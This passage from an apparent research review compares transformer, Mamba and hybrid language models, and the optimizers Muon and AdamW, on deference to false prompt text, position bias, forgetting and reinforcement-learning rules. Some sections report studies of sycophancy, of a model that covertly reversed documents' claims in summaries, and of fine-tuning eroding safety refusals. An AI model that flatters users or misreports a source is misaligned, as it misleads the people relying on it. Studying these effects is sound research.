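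Some measures of similarity would miss a change that adds the same vector to every activation, because the distances between activations stay the same. One of the scores that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use subtracts the average activation before comparing two models, which removes any such vector. If a love of cats amounts to one added vector, as Blank and colleagues found to be roughly true, that score would rate the cat-loving model and the original as identical at the layer where the vector is added.

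Gabriel and colleagues tried to use the similarities between their five models to predict which one would answer a question best. Choosing models this way never worked better than always using the strongest one. A question's position in the shared space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but mostly because the position reflected the type of question. Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual ones right. Among factual questions alone, the researchers found no clear link between position and correctness, though Pythia made too few mistakes on them for a strong test.

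## Do different architectures respond alike to false context and harmful requests?

Transformers and Mamba models represent text in similar ways, but they may still act differently when a prompt contains a false statement or a harmful request. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested matched pairs of models on prompts containing false statements, and the Mamba models repeated the statements less often than the transformers did. That could mean Mamba relies less on information in the prompt, or only that it is worse at extracting it.

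### A false line in the prompt

Sadi and colleagues compared five Pythia transformers with five Mamba models of about the same size, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and none had post-training.

The test covered 111 facts. Half were national capitals, and the rest were chemical symbols, currencies, authors, painters and planets. Each model got nine prompts per fact. One contained only the question, to check whether the model answered correctly without any added text. Six put a false statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among harmless lines like "Cows produce milk". The false statement came first, in the middle or last, in a text of 9 or 31 lines. The other two prompts put the true statement in the middle of the text. Each model got 666 prompts with a false statement. An answer counted as repeating the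 falsehood if it gave the false answer and not the true one.

The last two columns of the table show how often each model could read a true fact from a 31-line text when it didn't already know the fact.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehoods Pythia repeated, of 666 | Falsehoods Mamba repeated, of 666 | Unknown facts Pythia read | Unknown facts Mamba read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 312 | 271 | 25 of 106 | 41 of 96 |
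| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 68 of 70 | 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 83 of 84 | 14 of 14 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 28 of 28 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 16 of 16 | 7 of 8 |

At 2.8 billion weights, Pythia repeated 98% of the falsehoods and Mamba 85%. The gap was larger in the three preceding pairs. In the 31-line texts, the Mamba models in these four pairs gave the true answer on 20% to 68% of prompts, while the Pythia models did so on at most 4.2%. Four other transformers, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family plus SmolLM2, repeated at least 98.8% of the falsehoods in the 31-line texts. They were trained on different data from Pythia, so the tendency to repeat falsehoods doesn't seem to come from the Pile.

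#### The two controls

A model can't repeat a line it failed to read. Sadi and colleagues therefore checked whether each model could repeat a true fact from the text that it couldn't supply on its own. They excluded the smallest pair of models, which often failed. Mamba-790M passed every time and Mamba-2.8B nearly every time. Of the other two Mamba models, the 370M model missed a quarter of the facts, and the 1.4B model missed two of the only six it could be tested on.

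The other control was for prior knowledge. The Mamba models knew more facts, so they had more true answers to give in place of the false ones. When the researchers counted only facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without a text, the gap remained in all four larger pairs. At 2.8B, Pythia repeated 264 of the 279 falsehoods about such facts in the 31-line texts, and Mamba repeated 210. At 1.4B, Pythia repeated 235 of 243 and Mamba 63.

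#### Recall without a text

Sadi and colleagues also asked the two 2.8B models 200 hard questions with no text to read. Each model got three right, and the researchers concluded that removing attention doesn't change this kind of failure. But they acknowledge that scores so close to zero leave little room for a difference to show.

On the 111 easier facts, however, Mamba answered more correctly than Pythia at every size when given no text. The difference was small at 2.8B (103 to 95), but Mamba-790M answered 97 correctly and Pythia-1B only 27. The models may therefore differ in recall as well as in how they respond to a false line.

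#### The irregular pattern across sizes

Mamba's rate of repeating falsehoods doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. In the 31-line texts, the four larger Mamba models repeated 50.8%, 70.9%, 29.4% and 76.3% of the falsehoods, in order of size. The last two, at 1.4B and 2.8B, knew almost the same number of facts (105 and 103), so knowledge doesn't explain the jump between them. Two Mamba models trained on the same text can differ by more than Mamba and Pythia do at 2.8B.

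Each model is also a single training run. The paper reports a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the 2.8B pair, but that reflects variation between questions, and another random seed might have produced a different gap. If each pair counts as one observation, all four pairs would differ in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that, because the lowest of the four Pythia models, at 94.6%, was well above the highest Mamba model.

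The pairs also differ in training settings and in parts of the network other than attention, so Sadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the whole architecture family rather than to attention alone.

### Is deference to the prompt a disposition?

The prompts instructed the model to answer "using ONLY what the text says" and then asked, "According to the text, what is the capital of Australia?" They also included two worked examples of this task with invented facts. "Sydney" is the right answer under those instructions, so Pythia followed them, and Mamba made a mistake whenever it answered "Canberra".

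Sadi and colleagues interpret Pythia's answers as nearly unconditional deference to the context. The test can't establish that, because a careful person would also have answered "Sydney" if given no reason to doubt the text and no permission to contradict it.

#### The case for weaker reading

Mamba's fixed-size state may retain only a faint trace of a single line. That could be enough for the model to pass the reading check but too weak to override a fact it learned in training.

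Suppose the text supports the false answer with strength t, training supports the true answer with strength m, and the model gives whichever answer has more support. Let t be 5 in a transformer and 2 in Mamba. If the models haven't learned the fact, m is close to zero and both give the false answer from the text. If they have learned it well and m is 3, the transformer still gives the false answer, but Mamba gives the true one. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out this possibility.

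Several results fit this explanation. Mamba-2.8B repeated 93.7% of the falsehoods in 9-line texts but 76.3% in 31-line texts, while Pythia's share fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. Extra lines about cows and triangles don't make a claim about Australia less believable, so a model that was judging the claim should have repeated it about as often at either length. In the longer texts, Mamba repeated 86.5% of the false lines at the end but 63.1% of those in the middle. In an earlier pilot with familiar facts and 9-line texts, both 2.8B models repeated the falsehood every time.

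The reading check for Mamba-2.8B is also too small to settle the matter. A model that could read only 63% of such lines would still get at least seven of eight right about 14% of the time.

#### What weaker reading leaves unexplained

Mamba-790M repeated all 14 facts that were new to it but only 71% of the falsehoods in texts of the same length, so it could clearly use a text that didn't contradict its training. The 1.4B model failed to repeat falsehoods about as often in short texts as in long ones, so length doesn't explain its failures either.

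The Mamba models also resisted some kinds of falsehood more than others. They repeated 35% of those about authors and 37% of those about chemical symbols, compared with 67% for capitals and planets. Ordinary text closely links a book with its author, and gold with "Au", which would make m larger. The result therefore fits either a model that reads the context poorly or one that gives more weight to what it learned in training.

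The gap at 2.8B looks more like a limit of ability than a disposition. The 1.4B result is harder to classify and worth repeating with more seeds.

#### What would count as a disposition

Deference to context is a disposition if a model can report what a text says but tends to believe or disbelieve it when the prompt doesn't say which to do. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) come closer to testing this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer, and varied who made the claim. The models adopted a false claim more often when the prompt said its source had usually been right before, so they were reading the claim and giving it more or less weight depending on the source.

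The models differed widely in how readily they changed their answers. In a test that included both true and false suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user, may therefore be part of a broader readiness to accept new information. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

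A matched test of this disposition would need two kinds of question about the same false text. Asking "What does the text say?" would check whether both architectures read the false line equally well. Asking "What is the capital of Australia?" would then show whether each model answers from the text or from its training. When a text was present, Sadi and colleagues asked only the first kind.

### An earlier study of hallucination

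In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested transformers, recurrent models such as Mamba, and hybrids on 20 tasks. Some tasks measured factuality (whether an answer is true) and others faithfulness (whether it sticks to the prompt). Across all the tasks, neither transformers nor the other models hallucinated more.

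The architectures did differ on two tasks. On PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, the recurrent model Falcon-Mamba scored 0.7 and Falcon, a transformer from the same developer, scored 17.5. MemoTrap asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb, so a model fails if it recites the familiar version. Falcon-Mamba scored 58.8 on this task and Falcon scored 38.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models memorize less and follow the context more than transformers do.

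But the two Falcon models differ in training as well as architecture. The study also includes the Pythia and Mamba pairs, which share their training text, and their results lean the other way:

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | PopQA, Pythia | PopQA, Mamba | MemoTrap, Pythia | MemoTrap, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 0.0 | 1.9 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| 410M / 370M | 1.6 | 1.6 | 64.1 | 59.9 |
| 1B / 790M | 2.5 | 7.5 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
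| 1.4B / 1.4B | 4.7 | 8.5 | 56.6 | 47.5 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 6.0 | 11.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |

In these pairs, Mamba recalls more facts and follows the prompt slightly less, which agrees with Sadi and colleagues. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on too little text, about 300 billion tokens, to show the pattern seen in the other models. That may be true, but differences in training data could also have produced the pattern in those other models.

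#### Swapping layers in one model

Huang and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they replaced a quarter or half of Llama 3 8B's attention layers with Mamba layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to fresh starting weights in other copies of the model. They retrained the replaced or reset layers on the same text, then fine-tuned every version on the same instructions.

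| Version | Faithfulness before instruction tuning | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| A quarter replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Half of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Half replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 |

In the paper, the hybrids scored about four points higher on faithfulness than the attention-only versions before instruction tuning. Tuning made the attention-only versions more faithful but barely changed the hybrids, so the two ended with almost the same score. These scores are averages over several tasks with no repeated runs, but they suggest that a difference between pretrained models can disappear in post-training.

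### Does position in the prompt matter equally?

Models often use information better when it comes at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested this position bias on the 2.8B Pythia and Mamba models and on a 2.7B model of the later Mamba-2 design. They gave each model 800 questions with ten documents each, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through all ten positions.

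Pythia, Mamba and Mamba-2 all did better when the document came last than when it was in the middle, by 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Only Pythia also did better when the document came first than when it was in the middle, by 5.2 points. For Mamba and Mamba-2, those differences were −0.1 and −1.8 points. Changing a Mamba model's training text affected its overall accuracy but had no detectable effect on its position bias.

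But the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the architecture. In smaller tests, a different template cut Pythia's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. Putting the question both before and after the documents gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage at the start, where it previously had none.

Behera and colleagues also compared a pure Mamba-2 model with a hybrid that has some attention layers. Both have 8 billion weights and the same training data, tokenizer and depth. The advantage at the start was 2.7 points in the hybrid and 0.8 in the pure model, but the 1.9-point difference could easily be chance (95% interval −0.6 to 4.4 points).

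*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers with three models that have recurrent layers and found no position pattern that consistently separated the two groups. In one test, Falcon-Mamba favored the start of the prompt and Mistral, a transformer, favored the end. The models had different training data, so this doesn't contradict the result from matched models, but it shows that other differences between models can hide an effect of architecture.

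Position bias could affect safety because a company's instructions usually come at the start of a prompt. A model that makes less use of early text might follow those instructions less closely. This extrapolates from experiments on question answering, which didn't test whether models follow instructions.

### Refusal, sycophancy and social bias

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found that models without attention represent refusal in much the same way as transformers do. The models didn't share training data, and models that represent refusal similarly can still refuse at different rates.

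Post-training has a large effect on how models respond to harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, through its training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the final chat version and 7.6% for the final version trained for step-by-step reasoning. The chat version's rate was 3.0% after its first stage of post-training, and preference training then raised it slightly. A comparison of refusal rates between architectures would therefore need models with identical post-training to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

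Searches turned up no matched comparison of architectures for sycophancy or social bias, though one may exist. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked for internal signs of sycophancy in transformers and in a hybrid with Mamba layers. It found no clear signal in the part of the hybrid it examined, and infers that the Mamba layers hold the information instead. But the models weren't matched, and the missing signal may only mean that the method doesn't suit the hybrid.

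### Would the Chinese hybrids behave like Mamba?

Kimi K3 and similar models also have attention layers, which Mamba lacks and which can look up a particular line in the context. If Mamba resists false statements mainly because it reads them poorly, those layers should remove most of that resistance.

Experiments on other hybrids support this. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention layers in three hybrids, and the models could no longer retrieve anything from the prompt. But retrieval was still nearly perfect with 15% of the attention heads active. A few attention heads may therefore be enough for a hybrid to repeat a planted falsehood as reliably as a transformer does.

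The linear layers still contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that removing the earliest linear layer from a hybrid cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer in place. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that recurrent layers carry the information an attention layer needs for its search. Changing a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer also moved the model's answer toward the new fact. A hybrid could therefore differ from a transformer when the text conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

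The texts Sadi and colleagues used are only a few hundred tokens long, so even K3.1 Pro's sparse attention could cover each text in full. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

#### Size and post-training

K3 has about a thousand times as many weights as the largest Mamba model in these tests. Mamba's results varied irregularly between 370 million and 2.8 billion weights, so they give no basis for extrapolating to a model of K3's size.

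Post-training could also outweigh any remaining difference. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents whose main claim either agreed or conflicted with what the models had learned. For documents with unsafe or socially biased claims, Tulu 3 70B gave faithful summaries 90.9% of the time after its first stage of post-training. After preference training, which teaches a model to favor better-rated answers and leaves its architecture unchanged, the figure was 36.3%. In 46.9% of its summaries, the model now reversed what the document said without telling the reader.

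That 55-point change is much larger than the 13-point gap between Pythia and Mamba at 2.8B. The tests differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a hybrid's post-training predicts its deference to a document better than its attention layers do.

#### A better pair for the test

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) have already trained a closer match to the Chinese hybrids. Their 7-billion-weight model, described in *Olmo Hybrid*, closely follows Olmo 3 7B but replaces its sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, which leaves attention in one layer of every four. Both models were trained on trillions of tokens, and they also applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid.

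The hybrid doesn't seem to have Mamba's reading problem. After both models were trained on long contexts with the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid was slightly behind, with 92.8 against Olmo 3's 95.8. If the hybrid kept its own answer more often when a text was wrong, poor reading would be a less likely explanation.

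Merrill and colleagues didn't assess the hybrid's safety behavior. Giving both post-trained models the same false statements and harmful requests would test whether they respond differently, and the hybrid's design is much closer to Kimi K3's than Mamba's is. The two models also differ slightly in shape, training settings and later training data, so a small difference in their responses would need to be confirmed with a more closely matched pair.

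## Does the training algorithm change what a model learns from the same data?

An optimizer's effect is easier to isolate than an architecture's, because researchers can train two copies of a network on the same data and change only the update rule. Each rule still needs its own learning rate, however. In small networks, the choice of rule can determine which of two equally good solutions the network learns. In language models, the best-studied effect is on how much a model forgets during further training.

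### Digits with a telltale pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues built a training set of handwritten digits in which each image also contains one bright pixel whose position always indicates the digit. A network can classify every training image correctly using either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. To find out which it uses, they tested it on images where the two conflict, such as a 4 with the pixel in the position for a 3.

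In one experiment, the same small image network was trained with SGD and with Muon. On images where the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the reverse. Training for ten times as long didn't change this.

Both networks had learned both cues. A simple classifier trained on each network's last hidden layer could identify either the digit or the pixel perfectly, even from conflicting images. The two optimizers therefore produced networks that held the same information but differed in disposition, tending to act on different parts of it, though the networks were very small.

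#### Why the winner changes

Which network ignored the pixel better depended on how bright the pixel was. When it was faint, the SGD network was more accurate than the Muon network on digits without the pixel, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel got brighter.

The theory of simple networks suggests why. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, while Muon learns all patterns at the same speed. Dragutinović and colleagues describe the competition between two well-learned cues by giving each a share of the decision:

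share of cue 1 = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths the network has learned so far. If the digit is the stronger pattern in the data, gradient descent at first uses only the digit, while a Muon network halfway through training has learned both cues equally and gives each half the decision. If the pixel is the stronger pattern, gradient descent at first uses only the pixel. Muon still gives the digit half the decision, so in this case it does better than gradient descent.

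This explains the order of learning better than it explains the lasting difference between the two networks, because in the theory, networks trained with either method eventually learn the same patterns.

The comparison across pixel strengths also uses each network's peak accuracy during training. A developer who didn't know about the pixel would have no test to show the best time to stop training. The problem also depends heavily on the data. When only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, networks trained with SGD, Adam and Muon all reached almost perfect peak accuracy on digits without it. The optimizers still differed on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit.

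### Learning a shared rule or memorizing cases

A second experiment used a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound, with seven sources of input and seven kinds of output. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the correct answer depended only on the number. All the sources shared one hidden layer. The network trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairings of source and output and was tested on the other 35.

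When trained with SGD, the model found the rule shared by the 14 training pairings and could answer the remaining pairings correctly. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fit the 14 pairings perfectly but gave poor answers on the rest, because it had memorized each pairing separately.

Gradient descent favors the shared rule because every pairing contributes to the gradient for the part of the network that all pairings use, so that part learns faster than any part that serves a single pairing. Orthogonalization removes this speed advantage by making the update the same size in every direction.

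In the third experiment, a small transformer had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. With steps of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training data included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The SGD-trained model did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, while the Muon-trained model did badly on −2.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Muon makes language models worse at finding general rules:

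- Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step, so the result doesn't separate Muon from the optimizer it replaces.
- SGD lost its advantage when the researchers switched to the loss function that language models use, added layer normalization, or added the small networks that normally follow attention. Each of these is standard in a large language model.
- SGD also struggled when the attention heads were smaller.

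Updating the weights a few at a time helped Muon, but more weight decay and presenting the steps in a gradual order did not. This supports the explanation that Muon fails here because it trains all the heads at once.

### Does Muon learn better features?

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network like the one in the digit experiment, and ViT-S, a transformer, to classify labeled photographs from ImageNet. They also trained two sizes of GPT-2 on web text. Then they tested the image classifiers on photographs with noise, blur or bad weather, and the GPT-2 models on text with typing errors.

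The language results are perplexities, which are e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. For the photographs, the table shows the percentage classified correctly.

| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, damaged photographs | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, damaged photographs | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), text with typos | — | 39.7 | 37.9 |
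| GPT-2 Medium (354 million weights), text with typos | — | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon has the best average in every row, but on ResNet-18 it leads SGD by only 0.3 points. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of the language experiments because it doesn't train language models well.

Ruan and colleagues also tested how well the models adapt to new tasks. They froze the image models and trained only a new final layer, for instance to recognize flowers or cars. The Muon-trained models matched or beat the others on all four tasks. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on instruction data, using Adam for every model, the Muon-pretrained version reached a perplexity of 15.1 on the Alpaca dataset, versus 16.3 for the Adam-pretrained one. On Dolly, a second dataset, the gap was smaller than the variation between seeds.

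#### Whether the two papers conflict

The papers test different kinds of change, and Muon's tendency to learn many patterns at once can help with one kind and hurt with the other. Noise and typos make every cue less reliable, so a model that has learned many cues can still use the ones that remain intact. In the digit experiment, one cue stays clear but points to the wrong answer, and a model that has learned many cues is more likely to have learned that one and to follow it.

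The baselines differ too. Dragutinović and colleagues mostly compare Muon with SGD, and in their experiments Adam shares some of Muon's failures. Ruan and colleagues compare Muon with both SGD and Adam on images, but only with Adam on text. Adam and its variant AdamW are the realistic alternatives to Muon for training a language model, so the SGD results matter less in practice.

Some of Muon's advantage on damaged inputs in Ruan and colleagues' experiments may come from greater ability rather than a different kind of solution. They gave each optimizer the same amount of training but didn't stop the models at the same loss. Muon usually reaches a lower loss in that time, and a better model will often handle damaged inputs better too. Their theory compares optimizers at equal loss and finds that Muon still separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly than Adam. However, the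 theory covers only a one-layer classifier.

### Forgetting in small networks

Fine-tuning a network on a new task often damages what it learned before. Pascanu and colleagues tested whether the optimizer affects this, using Shampoo, which mixes the entries of the gradient as Muon does. They trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Averaged over the three tasks and ten seeds, the final network did better with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW. Because the researchers had stopped training on each task at its best point, they attribute the advantage to less forgetting.

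In a second test, the network was trained on only 0s and 1s, then only 2s and 3s, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even when the learning rate was lowered, while with Shampoo it still recognized some of the earlier digits.

The explanation is less certain than the result. Pascanu and colleagues expected Shampoo to store each task compactly, leaving room for the next one. The network's activations did have a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions they span. But Ruan and colleagues found that Muon produced a higher effective rank than Adam, averaging 6.9 versus 1.9 in ViT-S and 16.0 versus 11.1 in GPT-2. They think Muon's features transfer well because of this higher rank. If both high and low rank can accompany good results, rank alone doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave after further training.

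### Fine-tuning with the same optimizer

For language models, the fine-tuning optimizer has to be considered together with the pretraining optimizer. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained the small version of GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon. They then fine-tuned both models with each optimizer on mathematics, programming and general instructions. (This Liu is not the first author of Moonshot's Muon paper.)

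A single fine-tuning run can't give a fair comparison, because a model trained with a higher learning rate usually learns more of the new task and forgets more of what it knew. The researchers therefore tried many learning rates and compared how much the model forgot under each method for the same amount of learning. In every case, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the best tradeoff. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more. The result also held for Llama 2 7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW.

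Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 561 million weights, pretrained on about 11 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text lowered the Muon-pretrained model's perplexity to 71.6% of its earlier value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. For the Adam-pretrained model, the figures were 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon.

In their test of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the model's average score on five commonsense tests from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon, the mismatched optimizer. The model also learned less mathematics with Muon, scoring 57.4% on GSM8K compared with 61.7% with Adam.

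Adapters, which freeze the original weights, left the commonsense average slightly higher, at 57.7% with Adam, but the model learned less mathematics, scoring 59.6%. Liu and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate in ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. For every adapter result in their GPT-2 experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

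#### Why a match helps

Forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning changes a layer's response to the old data. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a weight matrix, Liu and colleagues approximate the damage as

forgetting ≈ ½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. A large ΔW does no harm if it barely affects those inputs.

An AdamW update changes each weight by about the same small amount, δ, so it can shift one output by at most δ times the sum of the inputs' absolute values. That sum is 1 for the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although both vectors have length 1. AdamW can therefore shift the output twice as much for the second vector as for the first. The limit for Muon depends only on the vector's length, so it is the same for both.

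Activations are more concentrated in a few large entries in models pretrained with AdamW than in models pretrained with Muon. AdamW updates therefore suit AdamW-pretrained models better. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this under strong simplifying assumptions.

#### Memorizing shuffled text

Muon's pretraining advantage over AdamW only partly carried over to fine-tuning, even when Liu and colleagues used Muon for both stages. After fine-tuning, Muon was clearly better on general instructions, slightly better on programming and slightly worse on mathematics. They suspected that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning the patterns in them, which would do the most harm when fine-tuning data are scarce.

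To test this, they mixed normal text with text whose tokens they had shuffled. Shuffled text has no grammar or meaning to learn, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. The table shows how often the trained models gave the exact continuation after reading 128 tokens.

| Optimizer | Normal text, next token | Shuffled text, next token | Normal text, next 8 tokens | Shuffled text, next 8 tokens | Final training loss |
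|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.31 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.44 |
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.14 |

The model trained with Muon memorized more shuffled text than the others and did worst on normal text. It also started memorizing earlier in training. But the final losses differ a lot, so the models were at different stages of learning. Comparing them at the same loss would show how much of the difference comes from what Muon tends to learn and how much from its speed.

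If the result extends to large models, which is speculative, a model trained with Muon might repeat more of the rare or private text in its training data.

### The advantage reverses with more data

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million weights on 150 million to 154 billion tokens. They then did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets covering mathematics, instructions and music. Like Liu and colleagues, they compared the best tradeoffs between learning and forgetting.

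For models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on mathematics, Muon pretraining gave a better tradeoff than AdamW at 2.4 billion tokens, but AdamW was better with more data, up to 38.4 billion tokens. Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout, so a developer who chose by pretraining loss at the larger token counts would have picked the model that adapted less well.

Larger models reach the crossover with less data for their size. On the same mathematics data, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight (about 9.6 billion tokens) in the 30-million-weight models and at only 10 (about 6 billion tokens) in the 600-million-weight models. The crossover point varied with the fine-tuning dataset, but the trend was the same.

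Kimi K2 trained on about 15 tokens per weight, or about 480 counting only the weights it uses for each token. Both figures are above the crossover for the 600-million-weight models. If the trend continued, AdamW might have given K2 a better tradeoff after fine-tuning, but this is a long extrapolation because K2 has over a thousand times as many weights as the largest model in the study and also differs in using a mixture of experts.

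#### A lower loss with less room for error

Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a measure of how easily a disturbance could change a prediction. A model gives every possible next token a score. The margin-to-spread ratio is

ρ = (correct token's score − average wrong score) / standard deviation of the wrong scores

Suppose the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 4. If the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 2, ρ is 4. If their standard deviation is 4, more of them come close to 12, and ρ falls to 2.

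Now add random noise of size σ to every score, and let κ be the standard deviation of the wrong scores. On average, the share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²)

If σ equals κ, that guarantees 84% for ρ = 4 and 57% for ρ = 2. Fine-tuning also disturbs the scores, so a model with a higher ratio should forget less.

In the trained language models, Muon had a higher ratio than AdamW when data were limited and a lower one when data were plentiful, which matches the reversal. The supporting proof covers only one update in a simple memory model and uses gradient descent in place of AdamW.

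#### How this fits the other results

Ruan and colleagues found an advantage for Muon. Li and colleagues say their own results agree, because the same advantage appears in their models when pretraining data are limited. The two groups also measured different things. Ruan and colleagues measured how well the language models learned the new task, but not what they forgot.

The studies agree less on which optimizer to use for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues confirmed that AdamW-pretrained models do best when fine-tuned with AdamW. For Muon-pretrained models, they found that neither optimizer was consistently better, whereas Liu and colleagues found that Muon was. The evidence for fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining is therefore stronger for AdamW than for Muon.

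Muon's weakness may also be fixable. *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Muon that calculates each gradient at slightly altered weights. It aims to find solutions that are less sensitive to small weight changes, and one of the problems it targets is forgetting during fine-tuning.

### What forgetting could mean for safety training

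Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. If a customer then fine-tunes the model on medical records or legal documents, it could forget some of that training. Rim and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make models less safe. An optimizer that causes more forgetting might therefore weaken refusals more.

This is an inference, because the optimizer experiments above measured forgetting as a higher loss on pretraining text or lower scores on commonsense tests. They didn't measure refusal, honesty, cheating or emergent misalignment. A small shift in a model's threshold for refusing could remove its refusals without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. A model could also forget many facts and still refuse every dangerous request.

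The risk would mostly concern open models pretrained with Muon, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot also used Muon in K2's later training, but a customer may fine-tune the released weights with AdamW. If the results of Liu et al. and Qu et al. apply to these models, the customer's model would forget more than necessary.

A direct test could start with two models that differ only in their pretraining optimizer. Researchers would give both the same safety training, then fine-tune them on the same harmless task until they performed it equally well, and compare how many harmful requests each still refused. Repeating the fine-tuning with the other optimizer would show whether the pretraining optimizer mattered more than a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers.

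### Different rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, AdamW or Muon still turns the gradient into a weight update, but another rule determines how each of the model's own answers contributes to the gradient. The Chinese developers have published several such rules.

DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to each prompt. It scores an answer with reward R by comparing it with the rest of the group:

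A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage A of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, so the model changes while it learns from them. The rules keep track of this with the ratio r between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. They differ mainly in how they use that ratio:

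| Rule | Developer | Ratio | What happens when the ratio gets too large in a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek | One per token | The token stops contributing |
| CISPO | MiniMax | One per token | The token still contributes, with a capped weight |
| GSPO | Alibaba (Qwen) | One per answer | The whole answer stops contributing |
| Kimi K2's rule | Moonshot | One per answer | A squared penalty pushes the ratio back toward a target |

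With a typical GRPO limit of 20%, a token in a good answer stops contributing to training once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A rare token reaches that limit when its probability goes from 1% to 1.2%, whereas a token already at 90% can never reach it. This is why GRPO dropped tokens such as "Wait" from M1's training, and why MiniMax replaced GRPO with CISPO.

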